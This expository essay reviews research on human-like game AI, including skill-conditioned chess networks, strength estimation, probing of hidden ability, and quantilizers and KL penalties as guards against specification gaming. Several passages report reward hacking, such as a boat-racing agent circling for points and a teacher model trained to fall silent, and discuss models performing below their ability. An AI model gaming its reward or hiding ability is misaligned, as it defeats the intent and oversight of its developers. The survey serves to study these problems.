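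Many players also complained that Allie blundered late in the game. This seems to conflict with its move-matching accuracy, which rises during the game, especially in the last few moves. Both can be true if most late moves are easy to predict and the few difficult ones decide the result. The study covers only blitz, because most of the available games are fast, so it is unclear whether the same search would match people who have an hour to think.

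### Using an engine to check human moves

Allie judges positions with a value estimate learned from people. Matilda, which Carlson published in July 2026, relies instead on Stockfish's scores for Maia-3's 16 likeliest moves. It turns them into a correction δ for each move:

new probability ∝ τ(a) × exp(δ(a))

This has the same form as Jacob and colleagues' formula, with the learned correction δ in place of Q/λ. Suppose Maia-3 gives a natural capture a probability of 60%, a retreat 25% and all other moves 15%, and Stockfish finds that the capture loses a knight. If the corrections are −2 for the capture, +0.5 for the retreat and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become 13%, 64% and 23%. No one has to choose λ, because the network learns from real games how closely strong players' choices follow the engine's evaluations. Before training, all the corrections are zero, so Matilda initially makes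 the same predictions as Maia-3.

To measure what the engine contributes, Carlson trained two versions on the same games by players rated 2800 or higher, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. Each version was judged by its average penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the move a person played. Stockfish's scores reduced this penalty by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% above 3000. Without the scores, the extra training improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Scores from Leela Chess Zero gave nearly the same results as Stockfish's below 3000, but a smaller reduction of 6.6% above.

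The engine's scores helped most, cutting the penalty by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top move lost to a tactic and the human player avoided it. This supports the idea that the human policy lacks calculation, but the figure excludes positions where the player fell for the tactic and the engine's scores would have favoured other moves over the one played.

The engine appears to help Matilda only at the very top, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Carlson had Stockfish evaluate all positions from players rated 2800 and above, but only those from rapid games for players between 2500 and 2800. Most games in the lower range were blitz, so Matilda had no engine scores for them and could hardly have improved much there. Search had already improved predictions at lower ratings, for Allie from 2300 upwards and for Maia at 1900.

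The difference is clearer in Go, where Carlson compared versions with and without search for both amateurs and professionals. KataGo's scores made almost no difference for amateurs of 5 dan and above, but they reduced the penalty by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professional games from 2025. Professionals in 2014–15 had not yet studied with superhuman programs, so the gain cannot come only from players repeating moves they learned from engines.

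Carlson reports only how well Matilda predicts moves. Allie's two search versions predicted moves equally well but differed greatly in strength, so we can't conclude from Matilda's better predictions that it would score 50% against players rated 3000.

### Estimating a player's level from the moves

Allie could match its opponents' strength because Lichess had already rated them. A new player has no reliable rating, and estimating one from results alone takes many games. After ten games against evenly matched opponents, the estimate is typically still off by about 110 points. Strength estimators also use the moves, which give them dozens of observations per game.

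Chen and colleagues presented a strength estimator in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (2025). *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimator gives each move a strength score that depends on the position, then averages the scores over a player's moves. It is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, which computes the chance that one competitor beats another from their strengths, much as the Elo formula does. The network learns to give higher average scores to moves from higher ranks. Chen and colleagues also added an artificial rank below all the real ones to make the estimates more robust. They reported over 80% accuracy in identifying a rank from 15 games of Go or 26 of chess.

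Kuboki and colleagues combined this score with the size of the player's mistakes, as judged by a strong engine, and the probability that players of different ranks would make the same moves. They took these probabilities from the nine Maia networks in chess and KataGo's human policy in Go, and summarised them for each rank by their geometric mean. If a player's four moves had probabilities of 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% at some rank, the mean for that rank would be about 25%. A set of decision trees then predicted the player's rank from all of these figures.

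They tested both methods on 11 groups of ranks in Go, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, and on eight groups of 200 rating points in chess, from 1000 to 2599. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Games available | Go: Chen | Go: Kuboki | Chess: Chen | Chess: Kuboki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 37.5% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 64.8% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
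| 20 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 79.5% | 86.2% |

After a single game, the combined method placed 83% of Go players and 79% of chess players in the right group or one next to it. That would be enough to choose a reasonable first setting for a program like Allie, which could then adjust as the player finished more games.

The size of a player's mistakes added little once the other evidence was available. Leaving it out changed the accuracy with 20 games from 91.7% to 91.9% in Go and from 86.2% to 85.0% in chess, while leaving out the human policies lowered it to 86.4% and 82.2%. The choice of moves is therefore better evidence of a player's level than the size of the mistakes, which is what most handicap methods control.

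Policies for much weaker players were useful even for judging strong players. An 8 dan and a 9 dan player both choose moves that a 7 dan player would find natural, so the 7 dan policy hardly separates them. The 1 dan policy separates them better, because the stronger player makes more moves that a 1 dan player would be unlikely to play.

Accuracy would probably be lower for a real opponent. In each test, Kuboki and colleagues drew the games at random from everyone in a rank group, so 20 games usually came from 20 different people, and their personal habits averaged out. One person's habits would carry through all 20 games, so a cautious player might consistently look weaker or stronger than their results.

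Chen and colleagues also used their estimator to adjust a program's playing strength. An estimator could also be used to check whether a program set to 1500 chooses moves typical of that rating. A weakened engine might get a plausible average score while playing moves that are improbable for every rank. The human policies could reveal such moves, but Kuboki and colleagues tested their method only on games between people.

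## What the skill setting changes inside a learned model

When Stockfish plays a bad move at a low Skill Level, it has usually found a better move but not selected it. An engine with a depth limit may never have found the better move.

With Maia-2, the cause of a weak move is harder to see. Set to a rating of 1100, the network may leave its queen under attack, but set to 2000, with the same weights, it saves the queen. The low rating may prevent the network from detecting the threat, or the network may detect it equally well at both settings but give it less influence on the choice of move at the lower one. *Playing Dumb*, by members of the Toronto group that built Maia-2, tests which explanation is right.

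### Positions where the rating decides the move

The researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 of its rating settings on positions from Lichess games, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the positions in which the model chose a wrong move up to some setting and Stockfish's best move at every setting above it. About 2.28 million positions qualified, and the study uses only the 1.15 million in which the move chosen at the lowest setting was a blunder.

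To measure knowledge, the researchers wrote down 172 yes-or-no facts, or concepts, that a program can determine from the board without searching. Of these, 128 are about single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover forks, pins, exposed kings, queens that can be captured, and structural features such as having two bishops. The concepts are relevant to the model's mistakes, since in 93.6% of the positions the low-rated move fails to deal with at least one that the high-rated move deals with.

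### Reading concepts from the network's state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal state. Maia-2's state, averaged over its parts, has 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating setting, using the state after each of the model's two attention blocks. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

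The probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one setting lost an average of about 0.4 points when applied to the others. Even those trained at the highest setting and applied to the lowest were right about 93% of the time. The network therefore represents these concepts at every setting, and in nearly the same form.

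Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its convolutional part processes the board before the ratings enter, and each attention block adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it. Any concept that the convolutional part has already computed is therefore likely to remain in the state, whatever the rating.

When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they probed it for a few concepts and found that the rating did affect how easily some of them could be read. Whether the player had two bishops or could capture the queen was equally easy to read at every setting. Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and its bonuses and penalties for individual pieces were easier to read at higher settings. These evaluations also became harder to read after the ratings entered the network, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment to the imperfections of human players.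 A low setting may therefore keep the facts about the board but lose some information about who stands better. *Playing Dumb* leaves out such judgements, along with plans over several moves, because a program cannot label them reliably from the current board alone.

### Recovering the better move

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it to choose its move. The researchers therefore changed parts of the model to see whether it would play better moves at the low skill settings.

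The researchers first retrained the output layer, which converts the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the model's parameters. They kept everything before it fixed, so the state that the probes had read did not change. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with at least 500 suitable positions. Each layer learned to choose the best move at all 11 settings.

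They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal state while it is choosing a move. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. They identified the features that best signalled each concept, amplified up to 20 of them by a factor of 2 to 20, and ran the rest of Maia-2's computation from the altered state. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

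The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions held back from training.

| Rating setting | Unmodified Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
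| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first column partly reflects how the researchers chose the positions. They used only positions that the unmodified model gets wrong at the lowest setting, below 1100, and right at 2000 and above. The band below 1200 combines two settings, so if the two count equally, the unmodified model finds the best move about 29% of the time at 1100–1199.

Both methods also made the model's moves address the concept more often. At the settings where the unmodified model had gone wrong, 93.7% of its moves failed to do so, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. Retraining the output layer reduced this share to 4.1% and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. Steering reduced them to 48.6% and 32.1%.

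### How much the recovery proves

The researchers argue that the information needed for the better move was already in the state and was not added by retraining, because a single linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. They also trained output layers only on states from the highest setting, where Maia-2 already chose the right move in every position. On states from the lowest band, these layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time, and in every band they came within 2.9 percentage points of the layers trained at all settings.

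At skill settings of 1200 and above, the new layers do not appear to improve the model's chess in general. When the researchers applied each layer to positions selected for other concepts, it did worse, on average, than the unmodified model.

Steering with random features shows that disturbing the state is not enough to improve the moves. Steering changed the accuracy of the original probes, which measures how easily the concepts can be read, by only 0.86 points on average, so the better moves did not depend on a large change in what the probes could detect.

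These controls do not rule out one important explanation. The researchers trained and tested each output layer only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it but the lowest-rated move did not. A layer trained for threats to a piece on e4 may therefore have learned to favour moves that save the piece on e4. Similarly, many weak players who would miss the threat in a game would find the right move if told that the piece was in danger. The layers' poor results on other concepts also fit this explanation.

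Steering gives a similar hint, because the experimenter chooses which concept to amplify. Both experiments show that the low-rated state contains enough information to find the better move once something outside the model picks out the relevant concept. A chess position contains many such concepts, and recognising which one matters is a large part of playing well.

The result is also limited to positions that show this switch from a wrong move to the best one, about 22% of the total. *Playing Dumb* excludes positions that the model gets wrong at every setting, where it may be unable to find the better move. Selection alone cannot explain the gains, since the random features had no comparable effect on the same kind of positions. But the gains provide little evidence about the mistakes that Maia-2 makes at its highest rating.

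A useful further test would be to retrain the output layer of Maia 1100, which learned only from games between weak players. If its accuracy rose just as much, Maia-2's recovery would not depend on having learned from stronger players, and the hint would become a more likely explanation.

The researchers claim only that their results support a difference in use, and they do not rule out other mechanisms. They also note that a repair at the output layer doesn't show where the weakness arises. The ratings enter at earlier stages, and the original output layer is the same at every setting.

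### What changes between the input and the move

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied those earlier stages in Maia-3, keeping the weights of the 23-million-parameter version fixed and raising the rating from 700 to 2500. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads, which combine information from different squares. Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed, then calculated the heads' average layer number, weighting each head by the change its removal caused.

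If removing the heads in layer 2 changes the score by 3 in total and removing those in layer 6 changes it by 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 4, even though layer 2 has the same effect as before.

Litman found this pattern in moves that fork the king and queen. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. At the highest rating, two later heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks as at the lowest, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them connects squares a knight's move apart.

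Blunders in the same positions became less likely as the rating rose, yet their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so the shift does not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. The main results come from one model size and a single author, who reports that initial tests on the smaller and larger versions of Maia-3 agree with them.

These results suggest that the rating changes more than the final choice between moves. At low ratings, the network may represent the pieces and threats correctly but make little use of the more specialised calculations it relies on at high ratings. Litman's method measures only the later heads' effect on the move's score, so it cannot show whether they perform the same calculations at low ratings without affecting the move.

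A model can also play below its ability without anyone setting a rating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a language model trained on 16 million Lichess games written as text, without the players' ratings. A probe of the model's internal state still classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so some of this accuracy did not depend on the model's training.

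Karvonen then derived a "skill vector" from the difference between the model's internal states in games by strong and weak players. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of the time against Stockfish at Skill Level 0. Adding the vector raised the win rate to 43.2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 5.9%. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the model predict how a game between weak players would continue. If so, much of its poor play came from imitating weak players rather than from an inability to find better moves.

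### Language models asked to play a novice

Language models raise the same question when people ask them to act as students, for example so that trainee teachers can practise. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a model trained to be broadly capable behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. They argue that the model cannot "unknow" expert methods on request, so its mistakes may be superficial departures from expert reasoning. A real pupil with a misconception tends to make the same mistake wherever the misconception applies.

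Their paper reports no experiments, but *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares a model with real students. The study used 630 remarks that ten university students made while thinking aloud over chemistry problems in a tutoring program. At each step, GPT-4.1 received the student's previous remark and had to produce the next one as a novice would. In another version, it also received the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback.

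The model's remarks were much longer and more coherent than the students', and often contained a nearly complete expert solution. After one student had said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and solved it in several steps. Giving it more information about the student made its reasoning even more coherent.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. It predicted an average 69% chance of their getting the next step right when given only the previous remark, and 83% when given the additional information. The students succeeded about 36% of the time. The prompts were deliberately minimal and did not describe how novices reason, so more detailed ones might do better.

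Newer models can sometimes hold back information that a character should not have. Zhang (2026) tested this with game characters in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. To allow for guessing, Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned the twin's details.

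In 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, characters revealed speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When Zhang asked the models separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. This excess over guessing was just as large in the scenes where the models had answered correctly.

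Five of six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests, so the failure is not inevitable. But small changes in the prompt could bring the failure back. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points in one test when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. In all these scenes the secret was in the prompt, whereas a model simulating a novice has to set aside what it learned in training.

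In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could set aside knowledge from training when simulating survey respondents who were told they had never heard of certain products, ingredients or organisations. The simulated respondents never claimed to know these items in 96 questions to each of two models. The researchers then had five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Even when told they did not know the items, respondents rated real ones with favourable reputations 0.32 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale than their invented counterparts. Some of this difference could come from the names themselves, because the matching was imperfect and no people rated the same items.

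Another approach is to remove knowledge from the model. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B to give wrong answers to selected questions about Python programming. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from about 85% to below 50% when they removed the most knowledge. Further training on the removed questions restored some of the lost accuracy. As with Maia-2's output layer, this recovery does not by itself show whether the model had kept the knowledge, because the training supplied the right answers.

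*Playing Dumb* argues that poor performance under one set of conditions does not prove that a model cannot do better. Evaluators should therefore vary the conditions, including the model's role and instructions, and test whether small, targeted changes improve its performance. The experiments do not show that language models adapt to skill levels the way Maia-2 does, or that a weak answer is a deliberate attempt to hide ability.

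## What the comparison shows about specifying behaviour

A short argument explains why weakened engines so often disappoint the people who play them:

1. The designer wants an opponent that plays like a person rated 1500.
2. The designer sets a score as the target instead: half the points against people rated 1500.
3. Many policies reach that score, and only some of them resemble human play.
4. The handicap method picks one of these policies without any information about how people play.

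The program is therefore likely to reach the target with moves that people would not choose. Score targets can still be useful if the developer starts with a human model, samples moves from its policy and adjusts the temperature until it scores 50%. The target would be the same, but every policy the developer considered would be based on human play.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call the general question the attenuation problem. A very strong system usually has some setting that steadily raises its performance, such as the amount of training data, the computing time or the search depth. A designer can turn this setting down until the system performs as well as a chosen group of people, but there is no particular reason why this should make it more human-like. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ask whether such reductions bring a system closer to human behaviour or move it further away and, if they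 don't bring it closer, whether there is another setting whose successive values match people at successive levels of skill. In chess, limiting search depth and using early training checkpoints did not produce this match, while varying the rating of the players in the training data came much closer.

### What carries over from chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because it meets three conditions, and few other activities meet all three. Chess programs are stronger than every person, so a lack of strength doesn't prevent them from matching a given human level. Websites record each move along with the position and the time taken, and people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone. The players range from beginners to the world champion, and ratings measure their skill accurately.

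In medicine, law, hiring and lending, as in games, equal overall performance does not guarantee equal decisions. Training a model on human decisions at a chosen skill level is harder in these fields. Hospital records may contain a doctor's diagnosis but not everything the doctor saw, and doctors rarely have ratings that would let a developer train one model on average doctors and another on excellent ones.

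Chess also has engines that judge moves almost perfectly, and results that nobody disputes. If a weakened engine scores 50% against players rated 1500, the score is correct, but it doesn't measure everything the designer wanted. In other fields, the score is often a poor measure of success. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It maximised its points by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

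The racing program searched for the behaviour with the highest score and found a flaw in the scoring. Stockfish's Skill Level only makes worse moves more likely, without any such search. Weakened engines are therefore evidence that an incomplete target can produce the wrong kind of behaviour even when the score is accurate and nothing tries to exploit it. They provide little evidence about how much damage a powerful optimiser could do with a flawed score.

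### Sampling from the best part of a base policy

Quantilizers, a proposal from alignment theory, combine a score with a model of ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer uses a base distribution over actions, a utility function that ranks them, and a fraction q. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution, then samples from them in their original proportions. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best action that has any probability in that distribution.

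Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and an engine estimates the expected score of each. The table compares quantilizers that use a human policy as the base with quantilizers that use a uniform base, in which every legal move is equally likely.

| Move | Engine's estimate | Human policy | Human base, q = 0.5 | Human base, q = 0.1 | Uniform base, q = 0.5 | Uniform base, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
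| Deep sacrifice | 0.80 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 7% | 33% |
| Quiet rook move | 0.70 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 7% | 33% |
| Knight retreat | 0.65 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 7% | 33% |
| Natural capture | 0.55 | 50% | 60% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Pawn push | 0.40 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 25 other moves together | 0.30 each | 5% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

With the human base and q = 0.1, the sacrifice and the rook move make up 5% of the human policy, and the knight retreat supplies the remaining 5% needed to reach 10%. Dividing by 0.1 gives the probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. With the uniform base, the top tenth is the best three of the 30 moves, so each has a one-in-three chance.

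Raising q weakens both versions, but it moves the one with the human base towards human play and the one with the uniform base towards random play. At q = 7/30, the quantilizer with the uniform base chooses evenly among seven moves. Its expected score is 0.53, almost the same as the human policy's 0.52, but it plays different moves, which is the attenuation problem on a small scale. It plays the natural capture only 14% of the time, compared with 50% for people, and one of the 25 poor moves 29% of the time, compared with 5%.

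Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) any cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base, and the designer doesn't need to know the cost for this limit to hold. Suppose the program is a teacher's demonstration partner, and the deep sacrifice is useless to the pupil, who cannot follow it. If that move has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, the human policy has an expected cost of 0.01. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.10, exactly at the limit, and a program that always plays the engine's top-ranked move has a cost of 1.

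The guarantee also holds for the uniform base, but there the base's cost is about 0.033 and the quantilizer's is 0.33. The guarantee limits the quantilizer's cost only relative to the base's, so it offers little protection if the base already behaves badly. MIRI says the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base, and suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them.

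MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a program uses q = 0.5 on each move separately, it can at most double the probability of any single move, but it can make a sequence of 40 moves up to 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely. Limiting each decision therefore gives little protection against harm that builds up over a series of decisions. Applying the method to whole games would restore the limit, but the program would have to rank complete strategies instead of single moves.

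Carey examined when the guarantee is useful. He splits true performance into the written score U and an unwritten part I, and assumes that in the human demonstrations I averages at least −k. *when to use quantilization* gives the reason for this assumption: teachers may forget to mention some failures in their instructions, but they should not often commit those failures themselves. If the written score can overstate true performance but never understate it, then

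expected true performance ≥ expected U − k/q

In the chess example, where k is 0.01, some optimisation improves the guarantee, but too much removes the protection. If the hidden cost is measured on the same scale as the score, the human policy is worth at least 0.52 − 0.01, or 0.51. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is worth at least 0.685 − 0.10, or about 0.59. With q = 0.01 it always plays the sacrifice, and the guarantee falls to 0.80 − 1, or −0.20.

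If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: a car that had to get out of a valley, a hopping robot, and a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points. In all three, programs trained only to maximise the flawed score exploited it and performed worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers had learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts and could only approximate the policy that the theorem describes.

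### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this kind of training therefore typically includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the one Jacob and colleagues used to keep their search close to human play, with the reference model in place of the human policy and the reward in place of the search's value. The solution therefore has the same form:

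π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference model, y an answer, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this formula as a simplified description of what such training produces, but inverts the constant so that a higher value means stronger optimisation.

The reference model corresponds to a quantilizer's base distribution, the reward to its utility function and β to q. Unlike q, however, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. With the engine's estimates in the table as rewards and β set to 0.1, the sacrifice rises from 1% to about 10%, as it did with the quantilizer, and the natural capture remains the most likely move at 39%. If we then add an absurd answer that the reference model gives once in a million times, and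 the reward model mistakenly scores it at 2.0, its probability rises to 61%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could not raise it above one in 100,000.

Replacing the reward with a rank removes much of this difference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each answer by the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. Only the top 23% of answers become more likely when β is 0.1, the top 5% when it is 0.01, and the top 1% when it is 0.001. Since no rank exceeds 1, the formula also limits the increase in any answer's probability to a factor of about 1/β, which is the same kind of limit that q sets.

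Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how large reward errors have to be before the penalty fails. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are relatively common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing the extreme cases, while hardly departing from the reference model and without becoming more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

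Even a perfectly enforced limit can fail if the reference model only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. Training for reward can then amplify those actions. Models of human chess play also give some probability to such actions, so sampling from one will occasionally produce a move that no player at the imitated level would consider.

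In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. Ten nats are enough for the model to adopt a behaviour that the base model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. The trained teachers used most of their allowance early on to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then used very little more. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

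The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 have since dropped the penalty for tasks where fixed rules can check the answer, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They say that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but warn that leaving it out invites reward hacking when a learned model supplies the reward. Keeping it doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers trained models against a flawed judge with penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting.

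The same penalty worked well for Jacob and colleagues in chess and Go, where a moderate search made programs stronger and better at predicting human moves. Their programs could check values by looking ahead, and the games' rules determined who had won. Such a search usually gives an absurd move a low value, so the optimisation has little to amplify.

### Objections to human-likeness as a target

All these methods treat human behaviour as a safe starting point, but designers don't always want a program to behave like a person. A model that imitates people faithfully also copies their errors, which suits a practice opponent but not a program that advises doctors. Copied errors are particularly unhelpful when a person is meant to check the program's work. Suppose a doctor and a program each misread 100 of 1,000 scans. If their errors are independent, they make the same mistake on about 10 scans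 and disagree on 180, so rechecking the disagreements could correct 90 of the doctor's errors. If the program misreads exactly the same scans as the doctor, they never disagree, and comparing their readings reveals none of the errors.

The usual reply is that a designer can correct the errors afterwards, by adding search or by selecting the better part of the human policy. This keeps some of the human character, but the designer has to decide how much to correct. According to *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), tying a model strongly to a reference model can prevent it from learning anything beyond that reference. Cohen and colleagues likewise accept that their method could limit superhuman ability, but they consider this a reasonable trade-off for avoiding catastrophic behaviour.

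Imitation also needs human games at the target level. These are scarce at the highest Lichess ratings, and a newly invented board game has none. A handicap method needs only an engine and a way to measure its results.

Imitation cannot specify play that no person has produced. A designer might want an opponent that is stronger than any human but still chooses plans a strong amateur can follow. No archive contains such games, so the designer has to supplement human examples with some kind of score. A network trained to imitate human play may also retain knowledge that its moves don't show when it is set to a low rating.

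Defenders of imitation can answer that a written score also has gaps, and that demonstrations convey requirements nobody thought to write down. Someone who wants to practise against club players could not list every kind of mistake they make, but a large archive of their games contains most of them.

### Partners for weaker players

Someone who works with a program may need it to understand how people play but not to play like a person. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this in two forms of team chess. Each team pairs a strong program, the senior, with a weak one, the junior, and the two cannot consult each other.

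- In the tag team, a coin toss before every move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it.
- In hand and brain, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The coin toss changes which moves are good. Suppose one move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the senior plays next but 30% if the junior does, because only one continuation works and it is difficult. Another move gives 75% and 65%. A program that assumes it will play every move itself would choose the first move. With a coin toss, the averages are 60% and 70%, so the second move, which leads to a simpler position, is better.

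The junior was Maia 1100 on both sides. The opposing senior was a small version of Leela Chess Zero with 1,500 nodes per move, which Hamade and colleagues estimate at around 3050. They built three seniors to compete with it:

- Tree adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia 1100, so its search expects moves like the junior's.
- Expector simulates the next two half-moves for every possible result of the coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. For hand and brain, it averages over the moves the junior might make with each type of piece.
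- Attuned starts from Leela's network and trains further on games played by mixed teams.

The table gives each senior's percentage score, with draws counted as half. The last row gives the score when Maia 1100 itself was the senior.

| Senior | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
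| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three purpose-built seniors beat Leela's team, although Leela was much stronger than any of them in ordinary chess. Maia's scores as a senior show that playing like the junior is not enough. In the tag team, Expector's moves lowered its winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's junior lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, which more than made up for the difference.

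Part of this advantage came from provoking mistakes by the other team's junior. A version of Expector that only tried to do this scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%. The 57.0% figure is probably more relevant to a person who wants a helpful partner.

Hamade and colleagues also replaced the human-like junior with a Stockfish limited to 25 nodes per move and calibrated to the same strength as Maia 1100. Expector, still expecting Maia's moves, scored 44.0% with this junior, down from 66.5% with Maia. A version designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0% with that junior and 43.5% with Maia. Although the two juniors were equally strong, a senior designed for one was a worse partner for the other than ordinary Leela was. A strength rating therefore leaves out information that matters for cooperation as well as competition.

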